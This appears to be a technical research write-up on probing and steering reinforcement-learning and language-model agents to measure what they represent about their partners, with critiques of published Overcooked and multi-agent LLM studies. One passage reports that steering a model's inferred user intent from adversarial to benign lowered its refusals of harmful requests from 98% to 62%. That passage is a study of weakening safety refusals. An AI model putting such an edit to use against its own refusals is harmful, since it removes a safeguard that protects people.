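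Editing the state along the probe's direction, by the amount the probe implied, had little effect on which action the model chose. Edits based on the differences between naturally occurring states, such as those for two copies of a map that differ in whether one square is blocked, shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently, especially in later layers. Random directions and edits fitted to shuffled data did not reproduce this pattern consistently. When Luo and colleagues used the state-difference edits to steer the smallest model, its success rate on 100 new maps rose from 14% to 30%.

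A failed edit along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that a policy doesn't use a trait. An experimenter should also try editing along the average difference between states from matched episodes with different partners. A successful edit can be ambiguous too. In the grid, the value changed because a square was blocked, so the edit may have carried information about the obstacle as well as the value. Steering shows only that the policy can respond to an edit, so erasure is a better test of whether the unedited agent relies on the information.

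An agent that still has its critic can be tested more directly, because the same edit can affect both the policy and value heads. In the corridor experiment, for example, the author could have recorded the value estimate alongside the action probabilities. If the injected corridor had changed the value as a new collision risk should, but the actions had stayed the same in every situation tested, this would have suggested that the critic used the partner's intent and the policy did not. If neither output had changed, the probe's direction would have been the first thing to question.

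## Training control agents, with a published Overcooked study as the test case

A network may represent a partner trait that its actions ignore. To find out why, the experimenter has to train new agents, each without one possible source of partner information, and check whether they still represent the trait. The experimenter can vary whether the actor and critic share a torso, whether a partner-prediction loss trains that torso, and what information the critic receives.

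### Expected readings in the kitchen

The first two choices give four kinds of agent in the original kitchen, where the agent sees all four of its partner's traits. Any prediction head in these agents takes its input from the actor's torso. For each kind, the table lists the least partner information the torso needs to minimize every loss that trains it.

| Agent | Traits the actor's torso needs | Minimum bits |
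|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Better job | 1 |
| Shared torso | Better job, pace | 2 |
| Separate networks, side-step prediction | Better job, side-stepping habit | 2 |
| Shared torso, side-step prediction | Better job, pace, side-stepping habit | 3 |

None of these losses rewards the agent for representing the name tag, so any information about the tag is unexplained surplus in all four agents. Two of the agents each need 2 bits, but about different traits, so the experimenter has to report the information about each trait as well as the total.

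Real networks can hold more information than the minimum, so comparing agents is more informative than any single measurement. Suppose a probe recovers 0.9 bits about the pace from the shared torso and 0.3 bits from the separate actor, and 0.4 bits about the name tag from both. Sharing the torso then accounts for about 0.6 bits of the pace information. The value loss can't have directly produced the 0.3 bits in the separate actor, and no loss explains the name tag information. Running an untrained network on the same inputs would show how much of the pace and name tag information passes through from the observations.

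Training all four agents also shows whether the value loss and the prediction loss interfere. If adding side-step prediction raised the reading for the habit by 0.7 bits in the separate actor but by only 0.2 in the shared torso, the two losses would probably be competing for the torso's limited capacity. An experimenter who added the prediction loss only to the separate networks would miss this.

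The experimenter can train a fifth agent to check whether the value gradient is responsible. This agent has a shared torso with a stop-gradient in front of the value head, so its minimum is 1 bit. It has as many weights as the ordinary shared agent, so extra capacity can't explain a difference between the two. But the critic may learn poorly from a torso it can't change, so the experimenter also has to compare the returns.

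### Handing the critic the partner's pace

With a shared torso, giving the critic the partner's pace as an extra input could reduce the partner information in the agent. This prediction comes from reasoning about the loss function, not from an experiment.

As in the section on shared networks, let one unit in the torso output z = u × p, where p is +1 for a fast partner and −1 for a slow one. The value head now also receives p directly, with a weight d:

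V = m + w × z + d × p

The squared error is (3 − wu − d)². If the head learns d = 3, the error is 0 even when u is 0, so the critic no longer needs the torso to encode the pace. The minimum for the shared agent falls from 2 bits to 1, or from 3 bits to 2 with side-step prediction.

The actual reading may not fall that far, because both routes learn at once. Starting from u = 0.5, w = 1 and d = 0, with small steps and one learning rate for all three weights, training ends with d about 0.71 and wu about 2.29, so the torso still supplies three quarters of the pace's effect on the value. The direct route should have a larger advantage in a recurrent agent that must infer the pace from behaviour, because the extra input is correct from the first update. The memory takes a long time to learn the inference, and by then the critic may have little error left to reduce.

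The extra input, the partner's pace, has to join the network after the shared torso. If the designer adds it to the torso's input, the actor receives it too, and the run no longer tests whether the actor can infer the pace.

Existing algorithms can supply part of this comparison. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 37 cooperative scenarios with both MAPPO and IPPO, a similar algorithm without the centralized critic. An experimenter could probe both sets of agents for the same partner trait, after checking in the code that the two algorithms differ only in the critic.

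### Matching agents on reward

An agent may hold little partner information just because it has barely learned to cook. Control agents therefore need to earn similar returns before their readings can be compared.

Tessera and colleagues provide a model for the comparison. They paired each recurrent agent with a feed-forward agent that had the same seed, environment and algorithm, and subtracted one return from the other. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, to test whether they tended to favor one type of agent. By this test, only 43% of scenarios needed memory for high returns.

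They also measured how much an agent's actions depend on its history beyond the current observation:

I(H;A | O) / H(A | O)

Here the H inside the brackets in the numerator is the history, A is the action and O is the current observation. Some uncertainty about the action remains once O is known, and the ratio is the share of it that the history removes. All the trained policies depended on history to some degree, even in scenarios where memory brought no reliable gain. In one communication task the share was only about 0.06, yet memory raised the return by 6.5 points. Comparing returns therefore tests whether the task needs the history, while the ratio tests whether the agent's actions depend on it. Neither measure isolates partner information, since an agent may also use its memory to track objects.

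To match control agents, the experimenter can save each one at regular intervals and compare versions with equal returns. Returns should match for each kind of partner, since agents with equal averages can behave in opposite ways. For example, a kitchen agent that always assigns the right job to fast partners but guesses with slow ones earns 10 with fast partners and 2 with slow ones. An agent that guesses with fast partners but is always right with slow ones earns 8 and 4, so both average 6.

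Matching by saved version can pair a quick learner's early version with a slow learner's final one because they have the same return. The value requirement changes as the policy improves, so the two critics may have needed different partner information. Reporting results for both the matched and the final versions lets readers see whether the choice of version affects the comparison.

### Running the same histories through every agent

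Separating the networks can also change where the agent goes and what it sees, as Garcin and colleagues found in Procgen. To keep this from affecting the comparison, the experimenter records episodes from every agent and feeds each recording to every network, so that all the networks have the same evidence about each partner. At each step, the network receives the recorded observation, and the recorded previous action if it takes one as input. The experimenter ignores the action the network would have chosen.

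Suppose the probes give these readings for the partner's pace, in bits:

| Network | Histories recorded from the shared agent | Histories recorded from the separate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Separate | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The agents differ by 0.4 bits when each is measured on its own histories, but by only 0.1 bits when both are measured on the same histories. The other 0.3 bits arise because the shared agent tends to go where its partner's pace is easier to see.

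Networks can perform badly on unfamiliar histories, and this is a serious concern in Overcooked. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten PPO agents independently, each alongside a copy of itself, and then paired agents from different runs. In the Coordination Ring layout, the average score was 214 when agents played with their own copies and 96 when they played with agents from other runs. The researchers then let every pair play, saved every tenth state and used those states as starting points for further training. No agent trained with a partner from another run, but the score with such partners rose to 198. They conclude that unfamiliar situations caused most of the failures, and that incompatible ways of cooperating played a smaller part.

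A control agent could therefore give a low reading on another agent's histories because it had never seen such situations. The same method can remedy this by starting some of every control agent's training episodes from states that the other control agents reached. It is also safer to begin in a layout where the problem is small, such as Cramped Room, where the scores in the original experiment were 259 with the familiar partner and 257 with the others.

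### Reporting every seed

Two runs of the same training code can produce agents that solve the task in different ways. After Gessler and colleagues added the extra starting states to training, about half of their Coordination Ring agents still scored around 200 to 220 when paired with a copy of themselves, while some found a more efficient strategy that scored around 300. An experimenter who compared one agent from each training design could mistake such a difference for an effect of the design.

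Choosing the run with the highest return makes this worse. The best of five draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If return and partner information correlate at 0.5 across runs, picking the best of five runs raises the expected partner-information reading by 0.58 standard deviations. This can also distort comparisons between conditions, because selection favours runs with more partner information only where that information raises the return. The gap between those conditions and ones where it brings no reward therefore grows.

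The number of runs limits what a paired test can establish. In a one-sided Wilcoxon test, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16 (0.0625) with four pairs and 1/32 (about 0.031) with five, and reaching it requires every difference to point the same way. With ten pairs, the result can still be significant if one difference points the other way. The experimenter should report the reading and the return for every run, including runs in which the agent failed to learn.

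### How Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their agents

The Overcooked study by Mon-Williams and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) is a good test case because its agents face nearly the same choice as the kitchen agent. Two cooks put ingredients in a pot and serve the finished soup. The trained agent has an extra action that sets which of these two tasks its partner works on.

The partner consists of two networks, one per task, that were fixed before the agent's training began. Its speed at a task depends on a cooldown, the number of time steps between its actions. In training, Mon-Williams and colleagues drew the two cooldowns independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. For testing, they used 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. The agent's own cooldown was always 2. They found that a faster agent was under less pressure to model the partner and learned a policy that ignored the partner's properties, while a slower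 agent had difficulty learning a good policy.

The partners have their own weights, so the study avoids the shared-weight confound in the corridor experiment of *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*.

The agent's memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with 128 numbers in its hidden state. The agent trained with PPO in 256 kitchens in parallel and received a reward for each soup delivered. For the first 5 million steps, it also received smaller rewards, which faded over time, for actions such as putting onions in the pot. The description of the training gives a total of 15 million steps, but the list of settings gives 10 million, so anyone repeating the study has to check which is right.

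Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this full agent with three baselines:

- A feed-forward agent, which has no memory.
- A single-partner agent, which has a GRU but trained with one unchanging partner.
- A non-influential agent, which has a GRU and trained with the whole range of partners but couldn't set their tasks.

No layout was larger than 5 × 5 squares. Across five layouts, the full agent earned more with test partners than the feed-forward and single-partner agents did. Its partners also spent more of their time on the task they were faster at, which shows that its assignments depended on their abilities.

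The reward comparison with the single-partner agent is weaker evidence. An agent trained with one partner meets unfamiliar situations when paired with others, and Gessler and colleagues' results show that this alone can lower scores in some Overcooked layouts. The training and test partners also overlap slightly. Cooldowns 2 and 3 appear in both sets, so 4 of the 25 possible test combinations also occur in training.

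### What the changing partners tested

In a second experiment, the partner sometimes changed partway through a 600-step episode. In the test, a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving was replaced at step 300 by one with the opposite abilities. The rate of soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved its partner mostly from preparing ingredients to serving. The agent's average hidden state after the change also resembled those from episodes played entirely with the new kind of partner.

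This is strong evidence that the agent uses information about its partner's relative abilities when it acts. Swapping the two cooldowns changes which job the partner does better but leaves the sum of the cooldowns the same, so it doesn't test whether the agent uses the partner's overall speed.

An experimenter could run the opposite test on the same trained agent by, for example, replacing a partner with cooldowns of 1 and 3 with one whose cooldowns are 7 and 9. Both partners are faster at the first task, so the best assignment may stay the same, although soup production will fall. If the agent's hidden state reflects the change but its assignments don't, the agent has information about speed that it doesn't use to assign tasks. The experimenter would also have to check the agent's movements, since it might compensate for a slow partner by doing more itself.

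A third experiment suggests that agents do compensate. The agent was "blind", meaning it received only its position, its orientation and what it was holding. Its partners only prepared ingredients, and they differed in how often they acted at random. With new partners, the agent delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a single-partner version and 1.08 for a feed-forward one. The agent could not set its partner's task, but its best action could still depend on how competent the partner was. The non-influential agent in the main experiment may therefore also have needed some partner information to act well.

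### What the probes measured

For the probe analysis, Mon-Williams and colleagues ran each of the three recurrent agents with 46 partners in every layout, for 20 episodes per partner. The test cooldowns allow only 25 combinations, so some of these partners must have had other speeds. The researchers then used single-layer linear probes to predict the partner's speed at one task or the other from the agent's hidden state.

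The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode. Their accuracy then rose over the episode in all three conditions. It was highest for the full agent and lowest for the non-influential agent, below even the single-partner agent.

In this kitchen, the sum of a partner's two cooldowns and the comparison between them are separate kinds of information, but the partner's speed at one task reflects both. Identifying which of the 36 equally likely training combinations of speeds a partner has would take 5.17 bits. Knowing only which task the partner does faster would take about 0.98 bits, if the agent assigned the same task in every tie. But a probe of an agent that represents only the comparison, including ties, could still guess the exact speed at one task 31% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Predicting the two speeds better than chance therefore doesn't prove that the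 agent knows more than the comparison. Separate probes for the sum and the comparison would show how much information the agent holds about each.

A further difficulty is that each probe received the mean of the hidden states from the start of the episode up to a given step, and this mean can contain information that no single state does. Suppose one unit outputs 1 whenever the partner has just acted and 0 otherwise. A single output is almost useless for estimating the partner's speed, but over a long stretch the mean is 0.5 for a partner who acts every second step and 0.125 for one who acts every eighth. The probe could then read the partner's speed from a network with no memory, and do so increasingly accurately as the episode goes on. Probing only the latest hidden state would avoid this.

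The probes' training and test episodes came from the same 46 partners, with 16 episodes per partner for training and 4 for testing. A probe could therefore score well by identifying the partner and matching it to a speed learned in training. Holding out whole partners would test whether the probe can predict speed for partners it wasn't trained on. The published score is a "distance-aware" accuracy, which can't be converted directly into bits.

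Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a baseline probe on random vectors with the true labels, which shows how accurate a probe can be from label frequencies and luck. Because the random vectors aren't computed from observations, this baseline doesn't account for partner information that any network would carry over from its observations. The single-partner agent is a better guide to that amount. Its partner never varied in training, so neither its policy loss nor its value loss rewarded it for telling partners apart, yet its probe accuracy still rose over the episode.

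### Could value prediction explain the readings?

Mon-Williams and colleagues stress that no auxiliary objective encouraged their agents to model partners. But PPO includes a value loss, and the listed value coefficient is 1.0. If the actor and critic shared a GRU, this loss could have trained the agent's memory to store its partner's speeds.

The published Overcooked study does not state whether the actor and the critic shared the GRU. Sharing would be unsurprising, since Gessler and colleagues' feed-forward agents for Overcooked send the output of one final layer to both, but this evidence is circumstantial because it comes from a different program. Anyone interpreting the published probes should first check the training code to see whether the GRU was shared.

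The non-influential agent provides the best evidence against value prediction as the main source. Suppose that in the kitchen, the agent sees a coin toss that decides the partner's job. The agent has nothing left to choose, so it needs no partner information to act. But the value still depends on the partner (10, 6, 4 or 0), so an accurate critic needs information about both the partner's better job and the partner's pace.

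| Kitchen agent | Minimum bits with a shared torso | Minimum bits in a separate actor |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the partner's job | 2 | 1 |
| Can't choose the partner's job | 2 | 0 |

In the Overcooked study, the non-influential agents, which could not choose their partner's task, showed much less partner information than the agents that could. A quick partner makes more soup than a slow one whoever sets its task, so knowing the partner's speed would still have helped the non-influential critic predict value. Its low reading therefore counts against the value loss as the main source of partner information in a shared network. It fits the explanation by Mon-Williams and colleagues that the need to allocate tasks is what matters.

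The strength of this argument depends on whether the actor and critic share a GRU. If they do, the value loss could have added partner information to the actor's memory but apparently added little. If they have separate GRUs, the value loss could not have affected the actor's memory directly, so the comparison can't show how strong its effect would have been with a shared GRU.

Other differences between the conditions weaken the argument. The full agent can make its partner try both tasks early in the episode, while the non-influential agent has to wait for its partner's task to change. Mon-Williams and colleagues write that this change came "halfway through training", but they say its purpose was to let the agent remember the partner's ability at both tasks, which suggests it came halfway through each episode. In that case, the agent had no evidence of the partner's speed at the second task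 during the first half, and no probe could have detected it. A low reading would then reflect this lack of evidence rather than what training rewarded.

The size of the value incentive is uncertain as well. If the non-influential agent learned to do most of the cooking itself, its returns would vary little with the partner, and its critic could predict them almost as well without knowing the partner's speed. The published reward comparison doesn't include this agent, so its competence can't be compared with the full agent's.

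Distinguishing partners could reduce the non-influential agent's value loss but not the single-partner agent's losses. If only the training losses mattered, the non-influential agent's reading should therefore have been at least as high as the single-partner agent's. It was lower, so something else affected the readings, probably a difference between conditions in how much partner information the agents' histories contained. That difference could also account for part of the gap between the full agent and the non-influential one.

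Finally, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained five seeds per layout and kept the one with the highest return. Their list of chosen seeds omits the non-influential agent. If they chose its seed the same way, selection could have widened the gap, because an agent that can assign tasks gains more reward from knowing its partner's speeds. The confidence intervals around the probe results don't address this, because testing one trained agent over many episodes can't show how much the results would vary between seeds.

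On balance, the study makes it less likely that value prediction was the main source, but it could still have contributed substantially. The behavioural evidence that the full agent uses its partner's relative speeds doesn't depend on how much value prediction contributed.

### Runs that would decide

Training four agents would help distinguish between the explanations. Two could set their partner's task and two couldn't, and each pair would include one agent whose actor and critic share a GRU and one whose actor and critic have separate GRUs. The table gives the expected readings of the partner's speeds from the actor's GRU when all four networks process the same histories.

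| Main source | Sets tasks, shared | Sets tasks, separate | Can't set tasks, shared | Can't set tasks, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | High | High | Low | Low |
| Predicting value | High | Low | High | Low |
| Observations passing through | About equal | About equal | About equal | About equal |

The published gap probably has both causes, and probes for the comparison and the sum would help to distinguish them. If the kitchen results carry over, separating the GRUs should reduce the information about the sum in the agent that sets tasks but leave the comparison readable. If the gap came mostly from unequal evidence, the agents that can't set tasks would have lower probe readings when each agent is tested on its own histories, but similar readings when all are tested on the same histories.

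Agents that can't set their partner's tasks should see the partner do both tasks about as often as agents that can set them do. The experimenter should copy the partner's schedule from an episode in which another agent worked with a randomly chosen partner. A schedule copied from an episode with the same partner would reveal which task that partner does faster, because a good agent assigns that task more often.

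The separate GRUs need their own epoch counts and gradient limits, for the reasons given in the section on shared networks. Mon-Williams and colleagues used 4 epochs and a limit of 0.25. Another run could give the partner's speeds directly to the critic, after the shared GRU, to test whether the GRU then learns less about them.

Erasure tests on the finished agents, with random edits for comparison, would then show whether their actions use what the probes find. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)* reports that adding a probe's direction for "dish" to the internal state of an Overcooked agent with a GRU lowered the team's score by 20 points. The reason was unclear because the state was a flat list of 64 numbers with no link to places in the kitchen.

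The published list of chosen seeds implies at least 100 training runs in the 225 GPU-hours of policy training, so the average run took at most 2.25 GPU-hours. At that rate, training ten seeds for each of the four agents in one layout would take only about 90 GPU-hours, and somewhat more with the second GRU. Cramped Room is a sensible first choice because agents there coped well with unfamiliar partners in Gessler and colleagues' tests. If the separate agent that sets tasks matches its shared counterpart on both reward and partner information across the ten seeds, the value gradient is not needed to explain the original finding in that layout.

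## Applying the measurement to language-model agents

The agents in the earlier sections learned their tasks mostly from scratch, but a language-model agent begins reinforcement learning with weights already trained on a large amount of text. Its partner may be a human user or another language model working on the same task.

### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text by many authors. The training loss is a partner-prediction loss like those of the smaller agents, except that the target is everything the author writes. Any trait that shows in an author's writing helps the network predict what that author will write next.

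Suppose the kitchen partner sends the agent messages. Partners with red name tags use British spelling 90% of the time, and those with blue tags use American spelling 90% of the time. When a partner is about to write "colour" or "color", a network that has recognized the writer's habit from earlier messages averages a loss of 0.47 bits instead of 1 bit, as in the side-stepping example. Pretraining never involved this kitchen, but it rewarded the network for distinguishing British from American writers, and here that distinction also reveals the tag.

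In the original kitchen, no loss rewarded the agent for representing the name tag, so any information it held about the tag counted as unexplained surplus. Pretraining can explain why a language model represents almost any trait that shows in writing, which leaves very little surplus unexplained. It is more useful to measure how much partner information each later stage of training added.

Instruction tuning, the usual next stage, trains the model on examples of good replies. If the loss is computed only on the replies, it rewards the model for representing a user's trait only when a good reply depends on that trait. For example, a child should get a simpler explanation.

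### Probes of what a model infers about its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, using 2,400 to 4,500 synthetic conversations per trait. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández trained similar probes at every layer for *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). After each user's introduction, they added an unfinished sentence that began "I think the" and named a trait of the user but not its value. Such a sentence can prompt the model to work out the trait on the spot, so a probe placed after it measures what the model can infer when prompted, which may be more than it represents during an ordinary task.

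Conversations also reveal traits in ways that take little inference. A user who mentions homework is probably young, and a simple word count could pick that up. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

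In one of Garg's tests, a network combined the results of several statistical studies. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The lower score therefore reflects less informative data rather than a loss of information in the network. Garg also revisited four influential probing studies of language models, including one on user demographics. Some of their claims held up against a floor computed from the text, but the text itself largely explained others. High accuracy on a user trait is therefore weak evidence of a user model unless the experimenter also reports how well the wording alone predicts that trait.

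In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the users in natural conversations, and used each model's own answers as the labels. Probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 on more statements of that kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. (These are macro-F1 scores, which weight every value of a trait equally.) Because the labels are the model's answers, the scores measure how well its internal state predicts what it would answer about the user. Measuring information about the actual partner requires the partner's true traits as labels.

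Holmov and colleagues also tested whether the inferred traits change outputs. They trained one linear map to compress the model's hidden state after a conversation into 128 numbers, and another to write those numbers into a second copy of the model that saw only the question, so that the second copy would give the same answers as the first. They then shifted the 128 numbers from one value of a trait towards another. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of answers about that trait, compared with 21% for steering the raw hidden state and 13% for a random direction. It also changed 37% of answers about other traits.

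Refusing a harmful request is closer to an agent's action than answering a question about the user is. Editing Llama-3.1-8B's inferred user intent from adversarial to benign cut its refusals from 98% to 62% on the same requests. Editing the inferred gender had about as little effect as a random edit. This is good evidence that the edited information affects what the model does, but it may not be information about intent alone. The steering directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and interaction style were nearly the same, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. Holmov and colleagues also took examples of adversarial users from a collection of jailbreak prompts, so the edit may have changed how the network represented the request as well as the user.

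Steering sometimes has almost no effect. *Social Priors* (2026) compares a language model with prosocial and antisocial variants of it. Steering the models along a persona direction changed their money transfers by at most $0.09. As with the failed edits in smaller agents, the policy may still read the trait along another direction.

### Value heads, separate value models and group averages

Designers can train a language model with PPO by attaching a value head to the model itself or by training a second model as the critic. They can also use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no learned critic. GRPO generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's return with the group's average. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to teams in a method called MAGRPO. The advantage of the g-th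 joint response in a group of G is:

A(g) = R(g) − (R(1) + … + R(G)) / G

R(g) is the total reward that followed the team's g-th response. Suppose the kitchen agent generates four job assignments for the same fast partner, who is better at A, and three of them are correct. The rewards are 10, 10, 10 and 6, with an average of 9, so the advantages are +1, +1, +1 and −3. With a slow partner, the rewards are 4, 4, 4 and 0, and the advantages are the same. Subtracting the average removes the effect of the partner's pace, although no network had to represent the pace to compute the average.

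| Method | Source of the value estimate | Does a value loss train the acting model? | What a reading of the partner's pace could reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a value head | A head on the acting model | Yes, unless a stop-gradient blocks it | Pretraining, the value loss or the text of the conversation |
| PPO with a separate value model | A second model | No | Pretraining or the text |
| GRPO | The average return of a group of responses | There is no value loss | Pretraining or the text |

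With any of these methods, the policy loss can also add information about the pace if the best action depends on it, which it doesn't in the kitchen.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, note that an actor and a critic that read the same history could share one model to speed up learning, but that their different objectives may then interfere. In a pretrained model, the value loss may add less new partner information than in a network trained from scratch. In the earlier one-unit example, the torso outputs z = u × p, where p is the pace, and the value is exact when wu = 3. If pretraining has already set u to 1 and the new value head starts at w = 0, then training in small steps with equal learning rates ends with w at about 1.59 and u at about 1.88. The pace signal nearly doubles in strength, but a probe that could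 already read it perfectly would show no change.

Many designers also add a penalty for moving away from the model's starting policy, measured by KL divergence. If β is the weight of this penalty, the best policy for the one-decision kitchen satisfies:

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp( (r_A − r_B) / β )

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two jobs. Suppose the starting policy gives job A to 80% of partners with red tags and 50% of partners with blue tags, whichever job they are better at. With β = 2, among partners who are better at B, the best penalized policy gives job A to 35% of those with red tags and 12% of those with blue tags. The reward doesn't depend on the tag, but the KL penalty gives the agent a reason to keep using it. An experimenter should therefore include the penalty among the losses that make up the learning requirement. MAGRPO sets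 the weight of this penalty to 0.

### Teams of language models

In the 2025 experiments with MAGRPO, pairs of small models wrote articles and programs together. In the programming task, one model wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function. On problems chosen because they divide naturally, a trained pair of 3-billion-parameter models passed 75.0% of the tests when they had a second turn to correct errors. A single fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model passed 66.7%, and the untrained pair working in parallel passed 40.1%.

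The 2026 paper compares MAGRPO with two methods that learn a critic. In CoLLM-CC, a separate language model acts as a centralized critic and receives all the agents' histories, the turn number and the progress on the task. In CoLLM-DC, each agent has its own critic, which receives the same turn and progress information but only that agent's history. In all three methods, each trained agent acts on its own history of prompts, feedback and responses.

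The table gives results in percent, averaged over five runs. The building tasks take place in Minecraft, and their scores measure how much the built structure overlaps with the target.

| Task | MAGRPO | CoLLM-DC | CoLLM-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Expanding abstracts into introductions | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Programming tests passed | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
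| Building words from blocks | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Building a house under attack | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

Compared with MAGRPO, the centralized critic made a large difference to the final score in only one task. It also sped up learning in the programming task, where CoLLM-CC became stable after about 2,000 steps and MAGRPO after about 5,000. MAGRPO needs many more model calls with each added turn, because every response in a group leads to a new group on the next turn. With two agents and four turns, groups of four responses would take 680 calls per episode, so Liu and colleagues used groups of two in Minecraft, which take 60 calls but give noisier estimates.

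These scores don't show how much the agents know about each other. The critic in CoLLM-CC is a separate model, so its value loss cannot train the actors' layers. The critic sees both agents' histories, but by the averaging argument for centralized critics, this doesn't let an actor tell what its partner has privately seen.

Each agent also trained with one partner, which was learning at the same time. In the programming task, the main coder often learned to write a fallback in case the helper's function failed. The coder may be modelling its partner, but a coder whose partner is always unreliable can also learn to do this as a fixed habit. This habit would be stored in the weights, like the agreed door in Dec-Tiger. Pairing the coder with helpers from other training runs, some reliable and some not, would show whether it adapts to its partner.

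Such readings are harder to interpret when agents share weights. The partner is then another copy of the same model, so information about how the model itself tends to behave also predicts the partner. *Stronger-MAS* (2025), which trains teams with another variant of GRPO, finds that a shared policy works better on some tasks and specialized policies on others.

Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, deliberately add partner information. Their method, BCMAAC, gives each agent a recurrent encoder that turns the structured information available to that agent, including messages from its partner, into a context vector for the language model. During training, extra heads on the encoder predict the partner's action and facts about the task that the agent can't see. The policy, value and prediction losses all train the encoder,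 while only the policy loss trains the language model. The critic receives only the agents' context vectors, so the value loss strongly rewards the encoder for including anything about the partner that affects the return. After training, BCMAAC drops the critic and the prediction heads but keeps the encoder.

BCMAAC beat an actor-critic baseline without the encoder on all six tasks, by 8.1 to 18.3 percentage points, but the two methods differ in several ways. Comparing the full method with a version that predicts only facts about the task gives a better estimate of the effect of predicting the partner's actions. In that comparison, adding the partner loss raised scores by 1.6 to 9.6 points. The largest gain was in building a bridge, a task with only nine examples in its training and test sets combined and standard deviations of 9.6 and 13.6 points. These results suggest that predicting the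 partner helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Because the method is trained to predict the partner's actions, a probe of the context vector would be expected to recover the partner's next action.

### Comparing checkpoints on the same transcripts

To separate these sources, an experimenter can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. The comparison needs a pretrained checkpoint, an instruction-tuned checkpoint made from it, and at least three reinforcement-trained versions of the instruction-tuned checkpoint. One version uses GRPO, another uses PPO with a separate value model, and the third uses PPO with a value head on the acting model. A fourth version with a stop-gradient before the value head would test whether the head's gradient causes any difference.

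The experimenter runs the same transcripts through every checkpoint and records the activations at the same layers and tokens, including the last token before the agent acts. The transcripts should come from all the checkpoints and cover partners with known traits. Each checkpoint needs a newly trained probe, because training can change the direction that represents a trait in the network without changing how much information the network holds about that trait. The probe's test data should include partners and phrasings absent from its training data. A pretrained model may never have seen the special markers that separate chat turns, so the main comparison should use plain text for every checkpoint. Repeating the comparison with each model's usual format would show whether the format matters.

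Suppose the kitchen agent reads its partner's messages before it assigns a job, and the probes give these readings in bits:

| Source of the reading | Better job | Pace | Name tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts from the transcript | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pretrained | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| PPO with a separate value model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
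| PPO with a value head | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Each of the three forms of reinforcement learning added 0.3 bits of information about which job is better, which the agent needs to act, so that gain did not depend on having a critic. The version with a value head has 0.3 bits more about the pace than the version with a separate value model. If the two runs otherwise match, this difference can be attributed to the value head sharing a network with the policy. No later stage added information about the name tag, and most of the information measured about it was already available from word counts.

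The agent with the value head has at least 1.3 bits of surplus partner knowledge, 0.7 about the pace and 0.6 about the tag. Based on the comparison, only 0.3 bits are attributable to the value head. An experimenter who tested only this checkpoint might credit reinforcement learning with the whole surplus.

Each difference between checkpoints is a net change. If instruction tuning weakened the representation of a trait and reinforcement learning then restored it, the first and last checkpoints would give the same reading. A stage can also preserve information that would otherwise have faded, which the difference would not show. If a probe already reads a trait almost perfectly, its accuracy has little room to increase.

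The GRPO agent in the table never had a critic, yet it still has 0.4 bits of information about the pace. Training without a critic removes one reason to learn the pace but does not erase what pretraining stored. In the one-unit example, the policy gradient for u is proportional to k, the weight that the action head gives the unit, so the policy loss leaves u unchanged when k is 0. Training can still weaken the signal in other ways, for instance when other features come to use the same units, but nothing in the reward specifically removes it. The networks of Ravichander and colleagues likewise kept information about tense from their inherited word vectors.

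The reinforcement-trained versions need similar amounts of training as well as the same starting weights. On the programming task, Liu and colleagues gave MAGRPO 603 updates and CoLLM-CC 2,110, and MAGRPO's learning rate was four times as high. If a probe found more partner information in one of these agents, the difference could come from the amount of training instead of the critic. The agents also need similar returns, because a critic-free control could give a low reading if its training failed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that unmodified GRPO is unstable with several agents and that normalizing the advantages separately for each agent restores convergence.

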